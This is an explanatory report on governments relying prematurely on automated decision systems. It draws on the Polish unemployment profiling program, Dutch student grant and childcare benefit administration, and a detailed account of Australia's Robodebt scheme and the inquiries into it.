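# Why some governments hand judgments to AI too early, and which safeguards held

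## What makes a government's use of AI for a judgment premature?

Governments use software to help decide, and sometimes to decide outright, who receives a benefit, who owes the state money, whom to investigate for fraud and, in war, which buildings to strike. The software ranges from fixed calculations to the language models behind chatbots. Scholars of law and public administration usually call the practice automated decision-making, and much of it is routine. But officials have also relied on systems prematurely, meaning before anyone knew how often the output was wrong, whether the law allowed its use, or how a person could get a mistake corrected.

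In Poland, for example, job centres began using a program in 2014 that sorted unemployed people into three profiles with different rights to training, subsidised work and other help. A clerk completed a 24-question form for each person, the program gave each answer up to 8 points, and a formula turned the points into a profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how clerks could overrule the result but had to type in a reason, and the software logged the change. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that clerks corrected fewer than 4% of profiles. About a third of the unemployed were given the profile that shut them out of most programmes, and according to the same study they could not appeal. The government withdrew the program in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the ministry's rules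 on personal data belonged in a statute, not a regulation.

### When a person signs and a program settles

A Polish profile is a consequential judgment, meaning an official decision that can deprive a person of money, rights, liberty or life. US federal policy has a similar category, "high-impact" AI. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memo from the US government's personnel office, repeats the official definition, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, civil rights, access to jobs and credit, or health and safety.

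Delegation means letting a system's output settle such a judgment. An agency can delegate openly, under a law or rule that has the computer issue the decision. It can also delegate without announcing it, when an official still signs the decision but nobody effectively checks it.

The Dutch student grants department handed its judgments to computers first in practice and then in law. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how its officials once judged each applicant themselves. They were street-level bureaucrats, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over what each one gets. The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store files and print letters. Each step it automated forced it to standardise the step before, which left officials less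 room for judgment. By the early 1980s they still formally made the decisions, but they could only accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they "merely pressed a button". In 1986 a new Student Finance Act spelled out the assessment in detail. Clerks then typed in the forms, the computer issued the decision, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

In what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still type in the data for each case. In a system-level bureaucracy, the data arrive from applicants and other agencies, and no official handles an individual case unless someone complains. Discretion then passes to the people who design the system, because they must decide what the vague terms in a law mean. The designers of the student grants software built in one interpretation of the travel-expenses rules, which the administrative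 court rejected. In Poland, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that ministry managers, with selected job-centre staff, settled the questions and the first scores, leaving little for the statistician who joined later to decide.

Automating government decisions is not premature in itself. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit claims in 2014 and decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens submit each year. (Child benefit is separate from the childcare benefit over which the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.) These are mostly standard cases, in which parents and taxpayers can check the data before the decision.

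Courts and regulators have had to work out whether a signature amounts to a judgment. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who could not get a loan after a poor report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. Because a low score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases, the judges held that producing the score was itself a "decision" whenever the lender "draws strongly" on it. They reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, since the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

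OPM applies much the same test to hiring. In its memo, it tells agencies to ask what actually supplies the justification for a decision, and warns that AI output may be the principal basis "even where a human formally approves the result". An official has made a judgment if they read the application and would have reached the same result from it, but not if they ratified the AI's summary. The test's weak point is that each agency applies it to itself, using its own records and the advice of a memo that urges it to adopt AI. Those records may not settle the question, because a rubber stamp can leave much the same paperwork as a real review.

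People often accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Understaffing can also leave output unchecked. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. Rojas was talking about AI agents doing IT work under tight limits, not about benefit decisions, but a benefits office that has lost its caseworkers also has too few people to check the output.

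How often officials overrule a system is only a rough measure of delegation. Jędrzej Niklas writes in *Profiling the unemployed* (HIIG, 2018) that for many Polish clerks the computer was "a definitive decision-maker". Others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted. Clerks who shape the result through the answers they enter don't need to overrule it, so the override rate of under 4% may overstate how far they deferred.

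### Rules, scores and generated text

The label "AI" covers systems that work, and fail, in different ways. Rule-based automation applies fixed rules that people wrote, without learning from data. The Dutch grants program and the Polish profiles were both rule-based, although Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur note that other scholars mistook the Polish formula for AI. Anyone who has the rules can work out a result by hand. Bovens and Zouridis point out that this kind of automation suits laws with an if/then structure much better than laws that only list the interests an official must weigh. The Polish statute was the second kind. It called for help "appropriate" to a person's needs, and the ministry turned that into points. An error in a rule affects everyone whose case the rule covers, so the damage can be very large, but an outsider who obtains the rule can usually find the error.

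A risk model estimates how likely a case is to be wrong or fraudulent. It finds features that went together with error or fraud in past cases, then scores new cases by how far they share those features. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) stress in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* that such classifiers rely on correlation, not causation. A feature can therefore raise a claimant's score even if it has nothing to do with whether that claimant cheated.

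A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, answers written instructions with text. An official can describe a category in a sentence and ask which of several thousand grants fall into it, without programming or a file of past cases. This convenience is risky because the official can use the model's output without assembling correct answers to check it against. Building a risk model at least requires a set of past cases with known outcomes, which the builders can use to check it.

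Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts by averaging people's income over the year, was rule-based, so it was not AI in the sense most people now use the word. The system that scored Dutch childcare benefit claims was a risk model, and the US officials who reviewed grants for cancellation in 2025 used a language model. The three cases are still comparable because in each of them officials let an untested output stand in for a judgment. The type of software affects which mistakes follow and how outsiders can detect them, but it does not explain why nobody insisted on a test.

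### Three tests

Handing a judgment to AI is premature if the agency does not yet know the system's error rate, has not confirmed the legal basis, or does not give people a working way to get mistakes corrected.

The error-rate test requires measuring, on cases like those the system will handle, how often it wrongly flags people and how often it misses what it is looking for. A pilot that measures something else does not count. The Polish ministry ran a pilot in 24 job centres in 2013 and used the results to rework the questionnaire and tune the formula so that about 20% of the unemployed would fall into the first profile, 60% into the second and 20% into the third. Nobody checked whether the profiles matched people's needs or their chances of finding work. The proportions also missed their targets, with HIIG giving the actual shares as 2%, 65% and 33%. Current American rules require more.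 OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, sets minimum practices for high-impact AI that include testing before deployment, according to the National Law Review's summary. An agency can test a system without its errors affecting anyone by having the system and officials judge the same cases and letting only the officials' decisions count.

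A government's use of AI for a judgment is legally premature if nobody with the authority to do so has confirmed that the law permits the system to settle that judgment. A general power to recover debts or investigate fraud does not establish that permission. The CJEU explains that EU data protection law prohibits fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person unless a contract makes them necessary, the person consents, or legislation authorises them and lays down safeguards. The Polish ministry had a first version of its algorithm ready in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the statute, and one participant told the researchers that the team did some things "a bit in the dark".

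To meet the correction test, a person whom the system has misjudged must be able to find that out, reach someone with the power to change the result, and get an answer in time to matter. The CJEU lists the minimum as a right to human intervention, to put one's own view and to challenge the decision. A right on paper can fall well short of the test. When the Netherlands automated its traffic fines in 1990, drivers kept a right of appeal to the public prosecutor, but the new collection agency at first did not want the public to contact it and left its telephone number off the penalty notice. Under the old procedure, a driver who could show that a road sign had been missing might get a lower fine, but Bovens and Zouridis write that the law no longer permitted this under the new one.

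By this definition, whether a use is premature depends on the evidence, not the date. The Polish formula was simple enough for a pocket calculator, but using it was as premature in 2018 as in 2014 because nobody had since filled the gaps in the evidence. Using a new model in its first month would not have to be premature if the agency had gathered the evidence beforehand. Governments can also wait too long. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, discusses what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma": acting too early may lock in poor measures, while waiting for fuller evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Xavier suggests that public bodies sort their uses of AI partly by how reversible an error would be, and decide in advance which events trigger stricter control or suspension. Nobody has tried this framework yet, but reversibility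 seems the right guide to how much evidence to require, since an agency can refund a wrongly collected debt but nobody can undo an airstrike.

### Base rates and the human alternative

Even a well-measured error rate is easy to misread, because its meaning depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that have the feature the system looks for. An imaginary agency has 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its risk model catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

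| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All claims | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

The model flags 5,750 claims, of which 800, or 14%, are fraudulent. The other 4,950 are honest claims flagged by mistake (false positives). The share of flags that are right is (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14. This share is low because fraud is rare. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same model would flag 8,000 fraudulent claims and 4,500 honest ones, and 64% of its flags would be right. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this problem. The model classifies almost 95% of claims correctly, but a model that never flagged any would classify 99% correctly.

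How bad this is depends on what a flag does. Flags are quite good for choosing which claims to investigate, since a flagged claim is about 14 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random. But if the flag itself stops the payment, 4,950 honest claimants lose their money so that the agency can catch 800 dishonest ones.

The agency may also be unable to fill in the table. If it investigates only the flagged claims, it will find the 4,950 but not the 200 frauds that the model missed, so it cannot know that the model catches 80%. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) describes this problem more generally. The data used to train a model often depend on earlier decisions, and some people never enter the data. Investigating a random sample of unflagged claims would let the agency estimate how many frauds the model misses, but it would also bother some people whom nobody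 suspects.

Officials make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is between the system and the people it would replace, on the same cases. The head of the old Dutch grants department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Officials there gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis write that an expert system "will not look out the window", and they cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when such systems fully supported them. *Compounding Injustice* (2020), a paper on prediction in criminal justice, reports a similar argument that statistical methods could greatly improve on human bail decisions.

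These are good arguments for automation, but they need error rates for both the officials and the system. An agency that has never measured its officials' errors cannot say that a system improves on them. A faulty rule can also do more harm than a prejudiced clerk, because it reaches every claimant in the country on the same day, while the clerk harms only the people who come to that desk, and a colleague might decide differently.

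### Ideology and institutional culture

Explanations of why officials skip the tests tend to focus on either ideology or institutional culture. Ideology is a shared set of beliefs about what the state is for, whom it should suspect and what technology can do. Institutional culture is an organisation's habits, above all how it treats bad news, legal advice, deadlines and dissent. One such habit is over-responsiveness, in which officials give ministers what they want instead of candid advice.

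Evidence of a government's ideology and its ministries' culture has to come from somewhere other than the AI system, because inferring a harsh government and servile ministries from a harsh system would be circular. Evidence of ideology can come from manifestos, speeches and legislation from before the government chose the system. Evidence of culture can come from internal records of how long a legal warning took to reach someone who could act on it, whether a bad test result changed the launch date, and what happened to the person who raised it. Comparing agencies under one government helps to separate ideology from culture, because the agencies answer to ministers with the same beliefs but have different habits. Comparing a single agency under successive governments also helps, because the agency probably keeps most of its habits as the beliefs of its ministers change.

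The Polish records contain some evidence of each. The ministry defended keeping the scoring secret by presenting the unemployed as people who would cheat if they knew it, which is a belief about whom to suspect. Some of the officials who built the formula described it as a way around a law they thought was bad and could not change, which has more to do with how an organisation treats legal limits. The program also lasted more than three years after the 2015 change of government, which is weak evidence, from one case, that the beliefs of the party in power were not the whole explanation.

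### Prevented, stopped, repaired

This report grades safeguards by when they took effect. A safeguard prevented harm if it acted before the system had harmed anyone, stopped harm if it cut short damage already under way, and repaired harm if it only brought compensation afterwards. The OMB memo's provisions fall under different grades. Testing before deployment can prevent harm, whereas the duty to have a plan for discontinuing a high-impact system that performs badly can only stop it. The Polish tribunal's ruling stopped the profiling about four years after it began, but could not restore training places that people had already missed.

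A safeguard such as a ruling can come too late for this year's claimants but still protect next year's. We therefore grade each safeguard by what it did for the first people the system harmed, because otherwise every late intervention would count as prevention.

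## Why did Australia keep Robodebt running despite legal doubts?

From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded repayment of welfare benefits based on a calculation that its own lawyers had questioned before the first demand went out. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and legislation, while the Department of Human Services paid the benefits and collected the debts. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, investigated both departments under Commissioner Catherine Holmes and reported in July 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her preface and overview, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) summarises the findings by chapter. On Holmes's account, the scheme survived largely because the government had already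 counted on the savings, and because officials who knew of the legal problem concealed it or deliberately avoided learning more.

### How averaging produced a debt

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they actually earn each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they have no work. Recipients therefore declare their earnings every fortnight. Employers, however, gave the tax office a total for a longer period and did not have to specify that period more precisely than the financial year. Robodebt's software converted these totals into fortnightly figures.

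The software compared the employer's total with the income the recipient had declared. If the two differed, the department sent a letter telling the recipient to go online and explain. If the recipient did not answer, could not account for the difference or agreed that the total was right, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the average as the person's real income for each fortnight. Where the person had received more than that income allowed, the software recorded an overpayment and the department demanded the money back.

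Suppose a person earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and draws benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly declaring no income. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
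|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct cut to the benefit | none claimed | A$0 |
| Cut after averaging | none claimed | 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 |
| Debt for the year | A$0 | 13 × 450 = A$5,850 |

The person owes nothing but gets a bill for A$5,850. Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights and hid it. It would also have worked here if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, because the software would then have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights of work. The method fails for people with intermittent earnings, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. Professor Whiteford, a social policy expert who reported to the Royal Commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that students are particularly at risk because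 the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He had warned about averaging in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he thought at the time that officials "can't possibly have done that".

Human Services had evidence of the problem even earlier. When its staff compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones in 2014, just over 95% of the amounts differed. That figure counts every debt of the wrong size, so it doesn't show how many people owed nothing. The department went ahead even though it had a measured error rate, which agencies in this position usually lack.

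### The recipient had to disprove the debt

Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Each year it picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment, and a compliance officer read each one. The officer asked the recipient about the difference and, if that did not settle it, required the employer to supply more specific payment records. Staff averaged income only occasionally, usually when the recipient agreed that the result matched what they had earned. The department was responsible for establishing that a debt existed.

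Under Robodebt, the employer's total counted as sufficient proof unless the recipient produced better evidence, which many could not do. The letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business and others were unhelpful. Human Services left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online, because the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. It also wrote to whatever address it had on file, even if the person had stopped claiming years earlier and moved.

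People who replied could be charged as much as those who did not. When they logged on, they saw the employer's name and their total earnings, and some confirmed these details because they were correct. Nobody warned them that the software would then average the total over the whole period, which might be a full year even if they had worked for only a few months. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and the department could add a 10% penalty on the assumption that the recipient had failed to report income. By 27 January 2017 the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to it.

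Holmes's legal objection follows from the wording of the Social Security Act, which bases entitlement on actual fortnightly income. The department therefore needed evidence of that income before it could say that anyone had been overpaid. An unanswered letter does not show what a person earned in a particular fortnight in 2011. A member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals reached the same conclusion in March 2017, and Human Services neither appealed nor changed its practice.

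### From a branch memo to a budget saving

Officials, not ministers, came up with the scheme. In June 2014, staff in the compliance branch of Human Services, who were under pressure to review more cases, wrote a minute proposing to use averaged tax data. They stated that the law was no barrier, citing a section of the Act that allows averaging only in specific circumstances. Britton and Ryman, the two officials who defended this reading, were not lawyers.

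In October, Social Services heard of the idea and reacted badly. David Mason, an acting director there, wrote in November that the proposal was "flawed" because the law required a fortnightly assessment. The department's in-house lawyers advised that a debt calculated by "annual smoothing" might not be consistent with the legislation. According to LSJ, Holmes found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

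In January 2015, Social Services sent Human Services a list of its objections, including the legal one. Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager in charge of the proposal, forwarded the list to two colleagues with the words "DO NOT FORWARD". Their replies did not address the legal point. Withnell then removed any mention of income averaging or the need for new legislation from the draft brief for ministers. After Social Services objected again, the final brief included a warning, quoted in James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt*, that legislative change "would also be needed". But a reader could not easily tell from the brief that averaging was the reason.

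Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the brief on 20 February 2015. It asked the two departments to work on the necessary changes in policy and law. Eleven days later, the departments had a draft budget proposal stating that the scheme needed no legislation. The version sent to the cabinet's expenditure committee added that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it on 25 March.

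Holmes rejected the explanation that officials had dropped averaging between the February brief and the March proposal, which would have removed the need for a new law. The projected savings had hardly changed, from A$1.2 billion gross in the brief to A$1.1 billion in the proposal, based on the same 866,857 reviews. Without averaging, the department could not have raised debts on that scale. She also said an honest version of the proposal would have required a retrospective change to the terms on which people had received benefits years earlier. Parliament and the public would certainly have opposed it.

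In May 2015 the government announced a package that it expected would save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt. Officials based the forecast on the weak assumption that hundreds of thousands of unexamined discrepancies meant a similar number of debts. A discrepancy does not always mean an overpayment, and staff had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files for each year, which had probably yielded most of the money.

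### Nobody tested it

Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, objected in 2014 that the branch was putting the proposal forward without testing it with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". A director shared her reservations but felt he had no time to act on them (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

The department ran a pilot in 2015, first with 1,000 recipients and then with 1,600. About 60% of them never responded, far more than the budget had assumed. The department used averaging when people didn't respond, so the pilot showed that most debts would probably rest on averaging alone. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the secretary (the most senior official) of Human Services, but in November 2015 a colleague reported Withnell's instruction not to send it to her. Holmes thought either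 that Campbell had heard the results orally and preferred to have nothing in writing, or that her staff were afraid to give her bad news.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, complained about the same fault early in 2016. She said staff had to ignore evidence that a person owed nothing, and wrote that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act". She took her concerns to her managers, and a year later to Campbell, who in Holmes's view failed to engage with them. Meanwhile, in September 2016, the department went from an online trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week. It had not properly evaluated the pilot, and it had put off testing the online screens with users until 2017.

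### Why it continued after January 2017

By Christmas 2016 newspapers were full of stories about people who had received demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom first heard about them from debt collectors. Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, when its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent. Instead ministers attacked the critics. Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, used information about individual recipients in the media, which Holmes called an abuse of power.

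Human Services still had no legal advice on the scheme when its acting secretary, Barry Jackson, asked for some on 6 January 2017, while Campbell was away. Holmes found that Campbell had officials stop work on the request because she was concerned that the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, might learn that it was unlawful. Social Services did obtain a new opinion from one of its lawyers, who advised that the department could act on averaged income "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case. Officials gave the Ombudsman that opinion but at first withheld the 2014 advice, then gave him a false explanation of why the two differed. His favourable report in April became the government's standard answer to anyone who questioned the scheme's legality.

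Later warnings were left in draft. The consultancy PwC prepared a critical report in 2017, and Holmes found that Campbell decided not to have it finalised. In 2018 Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz whether averaging was lawful, and the firm's draft advice in August was that it was not. The department paid the invoice but never had the advice finalised, and debts based on averaging continued for more than a year. Departments commonly left legal advice in draft, and adverse draft advice did not oblige anyone to act.

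Robodebt also continued under a new secretary at Human Services, Renée Leon, who replaced Campbell in late 2017 and had no part in designing the scheme. When a tribunal decision criticised it, she asked her chief counsel, Annette Musolino, "Did we make an error?" Musolino told her that the department had not. Holmes's explanation was that candid advice in 2018 would have raised the question of why Musolino had not given it in 2017. Musolino's lawyers would dispute this inference about her motive, but other officials were in a similar position. The longer they stayed silent, the more reason they had to remain so, because speaking up meant admitting that they had known. Leon relied on Musolino's assurance, and in March 2019 she told the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain".

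The savings were another reason to keep Robodebt running. The government had included the scheme in successive budgets and extended it to later years' earnings, so stopping it would have left a budget shortfall. Holmes concluded that stopping was never an option inside Human Services.

Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, forced the government to address the legal doubts by suing in the Federal Court in 2019. On 24 September, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave his opinion that averaged data alone could not establish a debt. Leon waited until 29 October to tell her minister, Stuart Robert. On 19 November, Robert announced that the government would no longer raise debts on averaging alone.

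### People and money

The government promised refunds in May 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose a central claim in a class action. According to Holmes, the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

Other counts of the people affected are higher because they measure different groups. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, which would include those who had not yet paid anything. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, spoke of more than 500,000 victims without defining the term. The figure of 381,000 is the clearest, since it counts people who got money back, but it leaves out some of those the department wrongly pursued.

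The A$1.751 billion probably includes the refunds, because the government could not have refunded A$746 million and written off a further A$1.751 billion if it raised only about A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts. The news agency AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* gives the amount wrongly recovered as more than A$750 million, roughly the same as the refunds. It also mentions a 2020 settlement of A$1.2 billion. Refunds account for about A$746 million of that and compensation for A$112 million, so the rest presumably consists of debts that the government agreed not to collect. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, 54% of those who received compensation got less than A$300, and one in four got less than A$50.

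Robodebt lost money. The government budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22, a total that covers the first package of A$1.7 billion and later extensions. The scheme saved an estimated A$406 million, but running it, suspending it and winding it back cost A$971 million, leaving a net loss of about A$565 million.

These sums leave out the harm the demands did to people. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who had just finished maternity leave, told reporters that in 2017 the government took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, although she had agreed to a payment plan. This left her unable to pay for her sick daughter's medical care, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). The Royal Commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the scheme pursued them. Holmes was confident that there had been other such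 deaths, but accepted that nobody could reliably count them.

### What Holmes blamed

Holmes found that ideology made the idea welcome. She described two views of welfare, one that sees most citizens as likely to need support at some time and one that treats recipients as a cost to reduce by any available means. Robodebt, she wrote, exemplified the second. Evidence of that attitude predates the scheme. The Liberal-National Coalition, which won office in 2013, had listed budget control and debt reduction as its second priority. In January 2015 Morrison said he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The government announced Robodebt in the budget together with a taskforce that included federal police officers, and ministers often spoke of the two together. Yet evidence before the Royal Commission showed that welfare fraud was minuscule. Most overpayments came from honest mistakes, which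 are hard to avoid when pay is irregular and pay periods do not line up with reporting periods. Tudge knew that fraud was a tiny share of the problem and did nothing to correct the impression that it was a large one.

She wrote that anti-welfare talk was "easy populism" and was not "confined to one side of politics". This even-handedness matters when judging her findings because her terms of reference came from a Labor government that had promised the inquiry at the election.

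Holmes attributed officials' concealment of the averaging to the departments' culture, and was struck by the lengths to which public servants had gone "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Ideology does not explain the concealment, because a government that believed in the policy could have put a bill to parliament and argued for it. Officials were over-responsive to Morrison, who had made his wishes clear, and gave him a proposal that met them with the legal obstacle removed. Holmes found that lawyers in both departments had lost their professional independence. Some said the culture at Human Services discouraged them even when they tried to question averaging. Rivalry between the departments made matters worse, since Human Services was reluctant to share its plans and Social Services did not usually share legal advice unless asked.

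Human Services and Social Services served the same government, but only Social Services resisted in late 2014, which is evidence against explaining the scheme by ideology alone. Social Services may have resisted more because it was responsible for the legislation than because it had better habits, and its resistance did not last. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, agreed in evidence that she had been told "unequivocally" of the problem, but she did not look closely at how Human Services could deliver the scheme without averaging. Holmes attributed this to Human Services' resistance to advice and the minister's wish to proceed. Two years later, Wilson was helping to defend the scheme.

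The evidence for these findings is good by the standards of such inquiries. The Commonwealth produced more than 958,000 documents, and many of the crucial exchanges survive in emails officials wrote at the time. The findings about why people kept quiet are less certain than those about what they knew, because Holmes had to infer motives from conduct and most witnesses denied the worst motives.

### What ministers and officials said in their defence

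Morrison told the inquiry that officials had presented averaging to him as an established practice. Holmes rejected this as untrue. Morrison also relied on the budget proposal's statement that the scheme needed no legislation. This defence was stronger, since Holmes accepted that Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, was entitled to trust the statement. But a month earlier Morrison had signed a brief advising that legislation was needed, and Holmes held that he should have asked what had changed.

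Officials argued that averaging was nothing new. That was partly true, but the older practice relied on the recipient's agreement or on other evidence that earnings were steady. Officials also defended the scheme by saying that about 80% of letters sent from July to December 2016 had led to a debt, while critics treated the other 20% as an error rate. Neither figure measured the scheme's accuracy, because the 80% included debts that the department had calculated by averaging, the method in dispute.

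Campbell conceded that the proposal was likely to mislead cabinet but called her failure to correct it an oversight. Holmes thought that implausible for someone so senior. Tudge said he had considered himself bound by the cabinet's decision. He improved the system in 2017, partly by requiring a manual step before averaging, but would not reconsider averaging itself. Robert said cabinet solidarity obliged him to defend government programmes. Holmes agreed, but did not accept that it obliged him to quote accuracy figures he knew could not be right.

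### Who answered for it

In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission: Morrison, Campbell, Withnell, Wilson, Musolino and Catherine Halbert, another senior official at Social Services. The commission at first declined to investigate. Curtis reports in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that it reasoned that the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct and that the anti-corruption commission could not impose sanctions itself. It opened an investigation in April 2025, under a deputy commissioner because the commissioner had a conflict of interest.

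The National Anti-Corruption Commission published *Operation Myrtleford* on 11 March 2026, and the government released the sealed chapter the same week. The commission found that Withnell engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while they prepared the 2015 cabinet submission, and that Wilson did so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared Morrison, Campbell, Halbert and Musolino.

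The commission applied a narrower test than Holmes had. It asked whether specific acts in 2015, 2017 and 2018 met the legal definition of corrupt conduct, and did not re-examine the scheme as a whole. An official can give bad advice, or none, without being corrupt in that sense. But the two inquiries seem to differ in emphasis on Morrison. Holmes faulted him for not asking an obvious question, whereas SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission attributed his failure to see that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. Both agree that the advice was misleading, so the clearance shifts some of the blame from the minister to the departments.

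Neither Withnell nor Wilson faces referral to prosecutors, because the commission judged that it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. This was partly because a criminal court could not hear the key admissions made during its investigation. Holmes had also sent allegations to the federal police, the public service commission and department heads, and the Attorney-General told parliament in March 2026 that all these investigations were over. Many of those involved had already left the public service by the time of the Royal Commission. Holmes recommended changing the law to make clear that the public service commissioner could investigate former agency heads, and to allow disciplinary declarations against former staff.

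The anti-corruption commission made no recommendations. It thought the government had already fixed the relevant weaknesses in the budget process and in how departments respond to the Ombudsman, and that this should prevent the same kind of corruption. Holmes, who had proposed those changes, was less sure. She wrote that whether a public service could resist another Robodebt would depend on "the will of the government of the day".

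## How did the Dutch state come to treat thousands of parents as fraudsters?

From the late 2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority ordered thousands of parents to pay back their childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, because of faults as minor as a missing signature. As in Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, and many could not. The ruinous debts came from a strict reading of the benefit law, which officials were already enforcing before the tax authority had a risk model. Many accounts of the affair centre on that model, which counted foreign citizenship as a sign of risk. The Australian departments had no such model.

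### Paid in advance, reclaimed in full

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the state's share ranges from a third for families on high incomes to 96% for those on low ones. Parents pay the rest, their "personal contribution". The tax authority's benefits department pays the benefit in advance, based on what parents expect to earn and how much care they expect to use. After the year ends, it works out what they were entitled to and reclaims any excess.

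The department required parents to prove they had paid all their childcare costs and to have a signed contract stating the hourly price, the number of hours and the duration. If anything was missing, it could set the whole year's entitlement at zero and demand all the money back, although the parents had already spent it on childcare. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, calls this the "all or nothing" approach. One witness, Professor Marseille, gave the example of a parent with a benefit of €10,000 who cannot account for €100 of a €1,000 personal contribution. Under a proportionate rule, the parent would repay a tenth of the benefit, or €1,000, but under all or nothing the parent would owe the full €10,000.

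Poor families owed the most because they had received the most childcare benefit. If two families each spent €12,000 on childcare and forgot the same signature, a family on the lowest income would have to repay €11,520 and one on a high income about €4,000.

The department could also penalise parents for missed payments that it had caused. One woman whose case reached the Council of State, the highest administrative court, had paid for childcare from January to August 2014. The department stopped her benefit during the year, in breach of the rules on suspension, and she stopped paying the provider. It then argued that she was not entitled to any benefit for the year, including January to August, because parents had to pay the whole year's costs and she had not paid in full for September to December. If she had received €1,000 a month, she would have had to repay €8,000 for care that she had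 used and paid for. The court sided with her in March 2017, but only because the department had stopped the payments unlawfully.

A family could lose several years of benefit over a single missing document. Michiel van Nispen (2024), the MP who chaired a second parliamentary inquiry, quoted Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, who called herself a hardworking mother who was always smiling. Then the tax authority sent her a letter demanding that she repay €125,000.

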